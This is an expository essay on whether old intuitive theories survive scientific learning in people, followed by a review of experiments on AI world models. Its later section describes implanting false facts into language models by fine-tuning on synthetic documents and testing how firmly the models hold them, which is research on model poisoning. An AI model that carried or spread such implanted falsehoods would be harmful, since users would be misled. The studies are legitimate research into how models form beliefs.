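| Statement | Correct answers | Average time | Fit with childhood theory | Share of documents with "alive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodiles are alive | 100% | 0.75 s | 4.8 | 1.4% |
| Oaks are alive | 94% | 0.91 s | 3.4 | 0.5% |
| Grass is alive | 88% | 0.82 s | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| Tables are alive | 100% | 0.90 s | 1.1 | 0.2% |
| Fire is alive | 77% | 1.19 s | 2.2 | 0.6% |

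A close fit or a strong association should make people more inclined to answer "true", which would help them with crocodiles and hinder them with fire. Both effects appeared. But the ratings explained 35% of the variation in accuracy between statements and 26% of the variation in speed, while word association explained only 10% and 5%. Controlling for the other measure barely changed these figures.

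The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The database contains published writing, which differs from what students hear and say, while the ratings came from the same group of students who judged the statements. The students also gave their ratings after a session of judging whether things were alive. They rated oaks higher than comets for moving on their own (3.5 versus 3.1). A young child who thought of life as movement would be unlikely to rate them that way, so the ratings may partly reflect biology the students had learned since. Even so, word association would have to be a much better predictor than it appears here to explain most of the effect.

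Tasks that depend less on words give similar results. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) describes experiments in which adults saw a wooden ball and a lead ball and judged which was more likely to float. They took longer when the wooden ball was larger. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes a study in which people watched moving objects vanish and then had to recall where the objects had last been. They typically remembered each object as slightly further along, on a path that fitted impetus physics better than Newton's. In viewers who knew Newton's laws, this was a sign of impetus physics that habits of speech could not explain.

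### Whether both theories are active at once

A delay does not by itself show that two theories are competing. Suppose a student uses only one theory to judge each statement. She takes 0.7 seconds to answer with her childhood theory and 1 second with the scientific theory, which she uses 80% of the time. Where the theories agree, all her answers are correct and take 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94 seconds on average. Where they disagree, only the scientific theory gives correct answers, and these take 1 second. Her correct answers are slower where the theories disagree only because none of them come from the faster childhood theory.

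If this explanation were right, the student's wrong answers would take only 0.7 seconds, and all her answers, right and wrong, would average 0.94 seconds for both sorts of statement. The delay would therefore disappear when wrong answers were included. But Shtulman and Legare found the delay whether or not they included wrong answers, and so did Shtulman and Valcarcel in most subjects.

So both theories probably suggested answers to the same statement, and the student had to settle on one. The children who guessed the colours of blocks may instead have used one hypothesis at a time. An odd statement, such as one about algae, may also prompt people to use the slower theory more often. The averages cannot rule this out, but the distribution of each person's response times might.

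If both theories are active at once, people do not have the simplest kind of repertoire of ontologies, in which only one is active at a time, depending on the context. But a student whose childhood theory still brings answers to mind has not replaced that theory either.

### Biologists, physicists and older adults

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental "Roots" in Mature Biological Knowledge*, tested whether undergraduates keep their old theories only because they have had too little practice with the new ones. They timed university biology professors as they classified things as living or nonliving. Like undergraduates, the professors were slower and less accurate for plants than for animals, though the gap was smaller. The professors did no better than the students on nonliving things, such as clouds and rivers (Scientific American, *Don't Know Much Biology*).

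That pattern suggests practice weakens an old theory mainly where people use the new one. Biologists' work can involve classifying plants, but it gives them little reason to think about whether rivers are alive. But Shtulman and Young point out that a biologist who studies chemical reactions inside cells may think about plants no more often than anyone else. Botanists would therefore provide a stricter test of whether practice has this effect.

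Shtulman and Harrington gave the 200 statements from the earlier study to 104 younger adults, with an average age of 19.6, and 48 older adults, with an average age of 65.1. The older adults were as accurate as the younger ones, but the disputed statements delayed them more. The childhood theories had not faded after more than forty extra years. Older people are slower at most timed tasks, which would lengthen any delay, so the result does not show that the theories had grown stronger. Science professors showed the delay too, but the study included only ten of them, and each judged statements on topics ranging from germs to light.

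Physical scientists can also revert to explanations they would normally reject. A teleological explanation says that something exists or happens for a purpose. Young children often explain natural things this way, saying for example that rivers exist so that boats can travel on them. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested whether scientists would accept teleological explanations when hurried. Eighty physicists, chemists, geographers and other physical scientists judged 100 statements, including "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Half the scientists had just over three seconds for each statement, and the others had as long as they liked. Jarrett (2012) covered the study when it first appeared online, in *The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors*.

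The hurried scientists accepted 29% of the teleological statements, and the others accepted 15%. Time pressure barely affected their judgments of simple false facts, so they were not just making more mistakes of every kind. But trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it, and a hurried reader might notice both truths and miss the claim about purpose, yet still reject simple false facts. However, scientists who were religious, or who thought of nature as one great organism, accepted more of these explanations under pressure than the rest did, and careless reading would not obviously produce that pattern.

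In a follow-up study, humanities academics accepted fewer teleological explanations than students but no more than the scientists did, so scientific training in particular apparently did nothing extra to suppress such explanations.

It is unclear whether learning more science increases or reduces the conflict. Bonar reports in *Science Fact or Fiction* that students in the 2012 study with more expertise in a subject showed more conflict. Shtulman and Legare found that students who had taken more science and mathematics courses judged the disputed statements about matter faster and more accurately, though the correlations of 0.20 explain only 4% of the variation. Both findings could be right. A student who gives almost no weight to the new theory has little to slow her down, and the same is true of an expert who gives almost no weight to the old one. The delay should therefore be longest somewhere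 in between. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same students as they learned.

### Old theories in damaged and healthy brains

Shtulman and Harrington also review studies of people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients who were asked what it means to be alive tended to mention movement rather than eating, breathing or growing. They rarely named plants as examples of living things, and they often judged the sun and the wind to be alive. They did as well as healthy people their age on similarly demanding questions about physical objects, so general confusion does not explain the errors.

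These patients presumably answered differently for years before they became ill. The disease may have prevented them from using their knowledge of biology, leaving a childhood theory that they had kept all along. They could also have formed a similar theory again, since animals still move and plants still appear not to. Healthy adults' delays are better evidence that the old theory survives alongside the new one.

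Shtulman and Harrington describe a brain-imaging study in which physics experts judged drawings of electric circuits, some of which looked intuitively right but could not work. When judging these, the experts showed increased activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with detecting errors and conflicts. The researchers concluded that experts still have the misconception and suppress it. College-educated adults showed increased activity in the same region when watching films of falling balls, even though they correctly judged it unnatural for a larger ball to fall faster. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* mentions later imaging work suggesting that the brain also retains the idea that moving things are alive.

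The circuit study's result has a simpler explanation. An expert who had only the correct theory would still notice that a circuit could not work, and this might make a brain region that detects errors more active. A novice who saw nothing wrong would not show this activity. To find out whether an expert is suppressing a misconception, researchers need cases that are correct but look wrong. An expert would detect an error in those cases only if she also held a theory that conflicts with them.

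### Changing the context

If context decides which ontology guides thought, it should matter a great deal. Shtulman and Young had 100 undergraduates judge statements about life and matter, and showed some of them a picture for two seconds between statements. Before statements about weight, for example, one group saw textbook-style force diagrams and another saw barbells and scales. The group that saw scientific pictures judged the disputed statements more accurately than the group that saw everyday scenes, but no faster. In a second study, 138 undergraduates became more accurate but no faster after a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions.

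The results fit better with the idea that context helps people choose between two answers after both have come to mind than with the idea that the diagrams made students think only in terms of physics. If the diagrams had done that, the everyday idea of weight would no longer have interfered, and the students should have answered faster. With only about 33 students in each group, though, the first study could have missed a small gain in speed.

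Context can more clearly affect beliefs that people openly hold. Shtulman and Young cite research in which medical settings led people to think of death as the end of bodily functions, while religious settings led them to think of it as a spiritual transformation. Someone who accepts both accounts has no reason to suppress either. She is more like the cook who thinks about salt differently in the kitchen and at the doctor's than like the student who hesitates over whether air has weight.

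People sometimes connect such accounts. Shtulman and Legare give the example of someone who believes that evolution directly produced living things' adaptations and that God was the more distant cause. That person may have one ontology with several levels rather than two ontologies. But Shtulman and Legare suspect that people rarely reconcile such accounts, because they would first have to notice the conflict and reflect on how they explain things.

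### The case for replacement

Before these timing experiments, most researchers thought that people who mastered a scientific theory replaced their earlier one. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey has made much of the case for this view. In *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, Carey (2000) argues that the main obstacle to learning science is the different framework students already have for understanding the same phenomena, rather than what they lack. Since that framework often works well for them, teaching has to change it as well as add to it.

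Carey distinguishes this from ordinary learning. A child who learns that crocodiles lay eggs adds a fact using concepts she already has. But a child whose idea of heaviness doesn't distinguish an object's weight from the density of its material can't simply add the fact that a small steel ball weighs less than a log but is denser, because she can't yet think it. She has to split one concept into two. In biology she has to do the reverse and combine plants and animals into a single category of living things. Once she has made such a change, she no longer has the concepts she would need to state her old theory.

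Johnson and Carey (1998), in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*, looked for evidence that the two sorts of learning are different. They studied ten people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which vocabulary is often much better than other abilities. Their average verbal mental age was 11 years and 5 months. They were compared with two groups of children, one of about the same mental age and one with a mental age of about six and a half. The people with Williams syndrome did about as well as the older children on questions that needed only more facts about living things, but performed more like the younger children on questions that required new biological concepts.

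This is good evidence that forming a new ontology takes more than collecting facts, although the sample was small. It doesn't show what happens to the old ontology afterwards. Shtulman and Valcarcel argue that if learners really rebuilt their concepts, they should no longer have access to the old way of thinking, but their experiments suggest that they still do. Shtulman and Young cite a 2017 study, which Carey co-authored, as showing that elderly adults make childlike errors about what is alive even without time pressure.

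A defender of replacement can still question how much of the childhood ontology has survived. A biology professor who hesitates before classifying an orchid as alive may have kept only the association between movement and life. A young child who thinks the sun is alive may also think it knows where it is going, and no experiment has shown that professors are tempted to think that. If only the association remains, the professor has lost her childhood ontology except for that one piece.

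Michelene Chi, who studies learning, thinks the change happens in the most general categories people use. Beginners tend to think of heat as a substance that flows into and out of objects. Correcting their beliefs one at a time may not help. For example, a student who learns that heat weighs nothing can go on thinking of it as a weightless substance. On Chi's account, the student has to recategorize heat as a process, and then questions about where it is stored no longer make sense. If she has never come across the right sort of process, she has to learn that category first. Chi and James Slotta tested this by teaching undergraduates about processes that arise from many small interactions before having them study electricity. The trained students later explained electric current better than students without the training.

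That result suggests that a missing category can hold learners back, but it does not show that experts stop using the original one. The physics educators Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish object that physicists move between categories too. A physicist may calculate how much heat flows through a wall, as though heat were a fluid, and in the next lecture explain heat by the motion of molecules. She knows when the fluid picture works, so she is not making a beginner's mistake. If Gupta and his colleagues are right, becoming an expert involves learning to use more than one ontology for the same thing.

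### Coherent theories and fragments

The arguments for replacement and coexistence both depend on the assumption that children start with a theory, which education researchers have debated for decades. Stella Vosniadou thinks that children's ideas about the physical world form a fairly coherent whole, while Andrea diSessa thinks that they consist of many small pieces of knowledge that different situations bring to mind.

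In Vosniadou's best-known study, from the early 1990s, she and William Brewer interviewed 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. They asked the children to draw the Earth and to say what would happen to someone who walked in a straight line for many days. About four in five gave answers that all fitted a single picture of the Earth, though often not the correct one. Some described a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. Others believed in two Earths, a flat one under their feet and a round one up in the sky.

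The children who believed in two Earths learned that the Earth is round without giving up the flat ground. They added a second object, a round Earth, to the world they already believed in, rather than acquiring a second ontology for use at school. Anything they cared about on the flat Earth could therefore stay where it was.

Other researchers repeated the work but let children choose among pictures or models instead of drawing their own. More children gave correct answers, and fewer seemed to have a consistent wrong idea. Vosniadou's group then compared open questions with fixed choices and also found that fixed choices produced more correct but less consistent answers. The critics thought the drawing tasks and open questions had confused the children and made their ideas look stranger than they were. Vosniadou's group replied that a child can recognise a globe as the expected answer without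 being able to reason with it.

A similar dispute arose over force. Vosniadou and Christos Ioannides reported that most of about a hundred Greek children and teenagers used the word consistently, in one of a few senses. Some thought force was something inside big or heavy objects. DiSessa and two colleagues closely repeated the study with American students and could not reproduce this consistency. When they added new situations, such as different ways of moving an object, the students' answers changed with details that the original categories left out. The answers were not random, but they did not follow from a single idea of force.

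DiSessa calls the pieces phenomenological primitives. They are simple expectations that people draw from experience and rarely think to justify, such as that more effort produces a greater effect, or that being closer to a source makes its effect stronger. The second expectation is useful around a campfire, but it misleads someone who reasons that summer is hot because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. On this view, learning physics largely means reorganising such pieces and learning where each applies, so an expert still uses many of the pieces she had as a child.

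More evidence of inconsistency would not necessarily show which view is right. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013) argue that conceptual change is slow and itself produces fragmented ideas, as children combine what they hear at school with what they already believe. Both views therefore predict inconsistent answers from children who have had some science lessons. Testing children who have had none would be more informative, since only Vosniadou's view predicts that their ideas will be coherent.

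The timing experiments do not settle it either, because a person could hesitate over moss whether she has a whole childhood theory of life or just a single expectation that living things move. Shtulman and Legare included statements about having DNA, which young children have no view about. Someone slow to accept that moss has DNA is probably connecting the old idea that moss isn't really alive with the newer knowledge that living things have DNA. Old and new ideas can therefore combine in one judgment, but a single old idea would be enough to cause the delay.

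If diSessa is right, people begin with many separate pieces of knowledge, rather than one ontology that a discovery could overturn or a repertoire of complete ontologies. Their goals could survive a new theory because each goal depends on only a few of these pieces, most of which the theory does not change.

### Conceptual profiles

In the 1990s, Eduardo Mortimer, a Brazilian researcher in science education, developed an account in which it is normal for old ideas to survive. He proposed that each person has a conceptual profile for an important concept, made up of several ways of understanding it, which he calls zones. In one zone of a profile for matter, matter is continuous. In another, atoms are tiny grains that have the properties of the substance, so copper atoms are copper-coloured and swell when heated. In a third, atoms are the particles of classical chemistry, and in a fourth, they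 are objects of quantum mechanics.

Mortimer's profiles are close to a repertoire of ontologies, and the strength of each zone works much like a weight. People differ in which zones they have and how readily they use them. A chemist uses the classical zone at work, but she can think of copper as continuous stuff when she buys a saucepan. Learning science adds zones and changes their strengths. It also makes the learner aware of the zones, so she can choose between them deliberately.

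This awareness distinguishes a profile from interference between theories. One of the false statements in the 2011 experiment was "Coats produce heat". A physicist who hesitates over it may still ask a shop assistant for a warm coat, but she will not expect the coat to heat an empty wardrobe. Her everyday way of talking works because she knows its limits. Someone who expects a block of ice to melt faster when wrapped in a coat is using the same idea without knowing its limits.

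What teachers should aim for depends on which account is right. *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching* suggests that they "stop the war on misconceptions" and pay more attention to whether the scientific idea lasts. That would make sense if old ideas never disappear. But Shtulman and Young used a tutorial that both refuted misconceptions and explained the science, and it made students more accurate. Teachers may therefore have good reason to challenge an old idea even if they can't eliminate it.

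### From slow answers to choices

An old ontology can delay an answer without affecting what a person does. The biology professors took longer to answer questions about plants than about animals, but there is no reason to think this makes them neglect their plants. In the timing experiments, people only had to press a key, nothing depended on the answer, and most delays were well under a second. For most decisions, people have time to notice a first thought and reject it.

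To find out whether an old ontology still guides choice, researchers would need to study decisions where the old and new theories lead to different actions, such as how to set a thermostat. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Willett Kempton found that many Americans treated a thermostat like a tap, turning it up further to heat the house faster. An ordinary thermostat only switches the heating on and off at a set temperature, so a cold room reaches 20 °C no sooner with the thermostat at 30 °C than at 20 °C. Kempton's householders may never have learned this, in which case they were acting on the only theory they had.

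A better test would use people who could explain correctly how a thermostat works. Without mentioning engineering, researchers could watch what these people did when they came home to a cold house. If some of them turned the dial to 30 °C, the tap theory, that a higher setting heats the house faster, would still affect their choices as well as slow their answers. The researchers could then remind them how a thermostat works and see whether the reminder also changed what they did in a similar case, such as turning up an oven to make it heat faster.

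## What experiments show about the world models of AI systems

Researchers can choose everything an AI system learns from, retrain it, and read the numbers inside it while it works, which they cannot do with a person. Most of the experiments use transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, which learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. The early results were mixed. Researchers could read the state of the board from inside a network that had seen only lists of Othello moves, but a network that gave good driving directions in New York had an implicit street map full of impossible roads. More recent experiments test whether a network uses one world model for everything or many partial ones.

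### A network trained on planetary orbits

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by treating its orbit as an ellipse. Newton explained the ellipse by a force between the sun and the planet that is proportional to the product of their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests which of these two kinds of knowledge a network acquires from orbits alone. The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each one as a list of positions, and trained a transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation.

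The researchers then fine-tuned the network, which means that they trained it a little further on a new task. The task was to give the force on a planet. If the network had been calculating forces all along, a few examples should have been enough. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples:

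| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. No two samples gave the same law, none gave Newton's, and three of the five formulas leave out distance. The method was sound, because it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when the researchers applied it to a simple program that used the true masses, positions and velocities. They also trained a network on an easier universe, where each system had only two bodies of similar mass, and got another wrong law.

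Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But the samples were random draws from the same set of test data, so nothing about a sample could have cued the network to switch between ontologies. More likely, the network's force predictions follow no short law, and the search program fitted the errors differently each time. The result is good evidence that this network had no Newtonian ontology, but not that it had five other ontologies.

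The researchers also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models at the time. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor, although all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. The prompt did not identify the values as forces, so the models may have had the right theory but lacked the cue to use it, like a physics student who does well in exams but still uses the idea of impetus to reason about everyday motion. The test was too small to show this, and more capable models have since replaced all three.

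### The same orbits and two different ontologies

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the first network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

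Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, the network was Keplerian. The researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, they could read the force with an R² of 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

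Newton's mechanics can predict a planet's next position from its last two. Suppose a planet circles the Sun at a distance of 1, in units where the Sun's pull at that distance is also 1, and someone records its position every 0.2 units of time. It has just moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If nothing pulled on it, it would repeat the same step and reach (1.020, 0.199). The Sun's pull moves it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, so it reaches (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. An ellipse is harder to determine from two points, but a hundred are enough.

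Networks can learn different ontologies from the same orbits, one of ellipses and one of forces, and the Keplerian network, which learned ellipses, was better at long-range prediction. Success at prediction therefore does not tell us which ontology a network has. Each network seems to have relied mainly on one ontology, and the researchers had to train a new network to change it, so the networks were not switching between ontologies to suit the context.

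The Newtonian result is also weaker than it looks. The Sun's mass was the same in every simulation, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Being able to read a quantity from a network also shows only that the information is there, whereas Vafa's team had tested whether the network would use it for a new task.

### Othello boards that allow the right moves

A network can also represent only as much of the world as its task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the moves of Othello games. The move the transformer rated most likely was legal 99.9% of the time, which might suggest that it tracked the state of the board.

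To test whether networks trained on Othello represent the board, researchers fine-tuned them on small sets of positions with arbitrary labels. A network that represents the board should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to different boards. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1, the transformer scored 0.70 for matching labels on identical boards and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. A transformer not trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, though frequently one that allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. Networks of every kind were also more likely to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both.

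These networks seem to have sorted positions by what a player could do next, which was all their training rewarded. This fits the idea that an ontology is a tool for some activity. But training on moves also helped the transformer learn other facts about the board. After further training, it could predict which player had more discs with 96% accuracy, while a transformer that had not first been trained on the Othello games reached only 75%. It must have kept a good deal of information about discs as well as moves. This resembles the separate fragments that diSessa finds in children's physics more than it resembles one ontology or several complete ones.

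### The speakers a language model imitates

The orbits and the games each followed a single set of rules, but language models learn from text by chemists, astrologers, novelists and medieval monks, who disagree about what exists. Working out what sort of person is writing helps a model predict the next word, so its answers may reflect the ontology of whichever speaker it is simulating.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah have developed this idea into the Persona Selection Model. As *R²A* (2026) summarises it, a language model learns to simulate many personas during pretraining, its first and largest round of training. Later training and the conversation so far determine which persona it expresses.

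If this is right, a language model that explains the planets by crystal spheres need not have a premodern ontology, just as a novelist who writes lines for a medieval astronomer need not have one. The novelist has one ontology, which includes people who have others. Current language models are good at this sort of writing. *Chronologic* (2026) compared modern models with Talkie 1930, a model pretrained on text from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Kimi K3, a recent model, had an error of 6.6 years on the paper's measure of how well a model keeps to a given date, compared with 12.6 years for the instruction-following version of Talkie. Talkie did better on a measure of authenticity, by 32 to 24. Kimi K3 still had its knowledge of the present, so old-fashioned answers alone do not show that a model has lost its modern ontology.

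It is harder to say what evidence would count against the novelist comparison. A novelist can usually stop when asked, and her own beliefs stay the same while she writes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) looked for something like those stable beliefs. The researchers replayed scripted conversations to a model, including one about the spiritual power of chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. They tracked an internal signal that normally separates true statements from false ones. The signal hardly changed for general questions, but it reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation, marking factual answers as false.

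A novelist would presumably keep her own view of chakras throughout, so the reversal is some evidence against the comparison. But the signal might track what is true according to the current speaker, in which case it should reverse. The stable answers to general questions do not settle the matter either, because a believer in chakras and a sceptic agree about most general facts.

### Familiar words in a new arrangement

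Language models can learn from examples in their prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, used it to give familiar words new relations to one another. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, then listed the words along a random path between neighbouring squares. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B only this list, without mentioning the grid, and had the model continue it.

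The model represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with the context. As the list of words in the prompt grew, the representations of words that were neighbours on the grid moved closer together, until a plot of the representations along the two directions in which they varied most looked like the grid. In a similar test with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer of the network, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, where the researchers had placed them. Both the old relation and the new one were present while the model processed a single prompt.

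The change was gradual at first and then fast. The model's accuracy rose slowly until it had seen a certain amount of text and much more steeply after that, so the curve has a bend in it but no jump. Larger grids needed more text before the bend. Park and colleagues considered whether the model was merely copying pairs of neighbours that it had already seen. On a ring of 50 words, the chance that a particular word has come up at least once in n random draws is

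1 − (49/50)ⁿ

This is 64% after 50 draws and 87% after 100. It rises fastest at the start, so it could not explain why the model improved slowly at first and faster later. The representations had also settled into the new arrangement shortly before the accuracy rose sharply.

The days of the week were a harder test, because they already have a strong order. The model's representations of them form a ring running from Monday to Sunday. The researchers arranged the days in a shuffled order on a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbours from it. The original ring survived in the two directions of greatest variation, and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. Given enough examples, the model's answers followed the new order, even though the old one stayed prominent in its representations. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to coexistence in people.

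The result supports only a modest repertoire, because an arrangement of words is much less than an ontology and a model may be unable to do much with it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models which had formed such an arrangement often could not use it flexibly, for example when an instruction came between the list and the question. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports better results when the prompt included worked examples, which had to contain both a walk and a matching question about it. But accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers scrambled the walk that the final question was about, so the models may have reached some answers by elimination, without using anything like a map.

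There is also a simple explanation in terms of speakers. Someone who writes a puzzle can use "apple" to name a square without changing her mind about fruit, much as chess players can use a salt cellar as a king.

### In-context learning as a weighted mixture

If a network combines several ways of predicting, a formula for the combination should closely match its predictions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, using small transformers trained from scratch. In one of their three tasks, a network sees coloured balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. During training, it repeatedly sees draws from a fixed set of urns.

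It could do this in two ways. A memorising strategy treats the urn as one of those in the training data and uses the balls drawn to infer which one. A generalising strategy allows for any mixture of colours and relies mainly on the balls drawn so far. Suppose the training data had only two urns, one 90% red and one 10% red, and the network has seen three red balls and one blue. Under the memorising strategy, this is almost certainly the first urn, so the probability of red is 0.89. The generalising strategy gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67. The researchers model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the two, as in the mixture model of the student who learns Newton's laws. If the weight on memorising, w, is 0.7, the network gives red a probability of about 0.82.

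They derive w from two assumptions. Networks favour simple strategies, and evidence for the strategy that fits the training data better accumulates with training, at a diminishing rate. The log odds on memorising are then

log(w / (1 − w)) = γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data than generalising does, and C is the penalty for its extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how fast the network learns. At first the penalty outweighs the evidence for memorising, so the network generalises. Later the evidence outweighs the penalty, and the network starts to memorise. When the training data contains many urns, there is more to memorise, so the change takes much longer. When the two strategies are almost equally probable, a little more training changes the network's behaviour a great deal.

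After the researchers fitted three constants for each task, the formula matched the networks' predictions very well, with an average R² of 0.97 in a task about fitting straight-line relationships. The formula's weights correlated at 0.98 or more with a direct measure of which strategy each network resembled.

The student's weights depended on the context, but w depends on how the researchers trained the network and is the same for every prompt. The network therefore blends two strategies rather than switching between them as the context changes. The prompt affects only what each strategy predicts, for instance by changing which urn the memorising strategy identifies. Both strategies also use the same ontology of urns, balls and colours. So the work supports neither view of ontologies. It shows that a weighted mixture can describe a network's predictions accurately, but not that the network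 contains two separate mechanisms, because the researchers compared only its outputs with the formula.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a language model as a mixture of personas whose weights do depend on the prompt. Each persona has an initial probability, which examples in the prompt raise or lower. As examples accumulate, the model's behaviour changes abruptly, even if each one adds the same amount of evidence. Suppose the odds on an unusual persona start at 1 to 1,000 and each example of its speech doubles them. Its probability is still only 3% after 5 examples, but it is about 50% after 10 and 97% after 15.

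Researchers can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which in this account changes the initial odds. If steering multiplied those odds by eight, the persona would reach 50% after 7 examples instead of 10. In tests of five kinds of persona, the sudden changes and the effect of steering matched the predictions. This is good evidence that a language model has a repertoire of speakers. Whether it also has a repertoire of ontologies depends on how much the speakers differ in what they think exists.

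### False facts from synthetic documents

Examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters, so the model still has its old knowledge when the conversation ends. Further training might replace it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in language models, one at a time. For each fact, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news stories and textbook chapters, written as if the fact were true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

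One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers tested how far it spread by giving the model tasks that did not mention it: writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. The model's answers generally fitted the higher temperature. This favours a single, fairly connected world model, because a new fact about cakes should have had little effect on a maintenance budget if the model's knowledge of baking consisted of isolated pieces. The ontology did not change, however, since the model had the same kinds of thing, such as ovens, cakes and temperatures, before and after the training.

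Telling a model the false fact in a carefully written prompt spread the fact through its answers about as well as training did. But the prompted model tended to abandon the fact, as a speaker might drop a role, when a second model argued against it for four turns. The trained model usually defended it. It made little difference to warn the trained model that its recent training had included something false and tell it to answer from first principles, or to give it more time to reason.

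The results were different for claims that contradict basic science. One claim was that gravity falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. Under such a law, a slight disturbance would send a planet in a circular orbit spiralling into the Sun or away from it. After training, the model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it identified the law as false.

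This looks like a repertoire, with one theory for solving problems and another for checking text. The two differ only in an exponent, so they are rival theories within a single ontology. The question was also leading, because asking what is wrong with a text implies that something is. A person only slightly more confident in the cube than in the square might use the cube in a calculation and still name it as the most likely mistake. A neutral question, such as whether the text contained any errors, would be a fairer test.

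Slocum and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. A standard test classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. A stricter test could still distinguish most implanted facts from real knowledge, except for plausible claims about recent events. It relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations, as one would expect if the model treated an implausible fact as part of a story. The researchers warn that the test may also have picked up on the unusually large number of words for surprise in the synthetic documents.

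A belief that a model holds only in certain contexts seems to be less secure than one it has been trained to hold in every context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents in which each false fact appeared under a special tag, so that the model would accept whatever facts the tag contained. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but under repeated challenges the model gave up these beliefs more readily than beliefs implanted by the usual method, which used 10,000 documents per fact instead of a few hundred. Context can also change what a model says when nobody is trying to persuade it. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) examines shifts that occur while a model reads or does research. It tracks the model's actions as well as its statements, which is useful because a simulated speaker might say one thing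 while the model continues to act on another.

### Narrow training that changes the speaker

Some training affects a model's answers far beyond the subject it covers. Researchers have reported that a language model fine-tuned on outdated bird names may answer questions about other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century. This is striking because old bird names imply nothing about subjects such as recent inventions, and a person who learned that ornithologists had gone back to an old name would not conclude that the telegraph was new.

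De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, measured a similar change more closely. He fine-tuned a version of the language model Qwen on pre-Copernican astronomy, including Ptolemy and Aristotle, then had it complete sentences about the planets and the seasons. A second language model labelled the explanatory framework of each of the 560 completions, counting it as premodern if it used things such as celestial spheres and epicycles, and separately recorded whether the completion put the Earth at the centre.

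About 23% of the completions used a premodern framework before the training, and about 56% did afterwards. Within each framework, the share that put the Earth at the centre hardly changed. The model gave geocentric answers more often mainly because it used the premodern framework more often. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all premodern completions are geocentric and only 2% of the others are. If those shares stayed fixed, the overall geocentric share would still rise from 0.23 × 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.02 = 13% to 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.02 = 29%.

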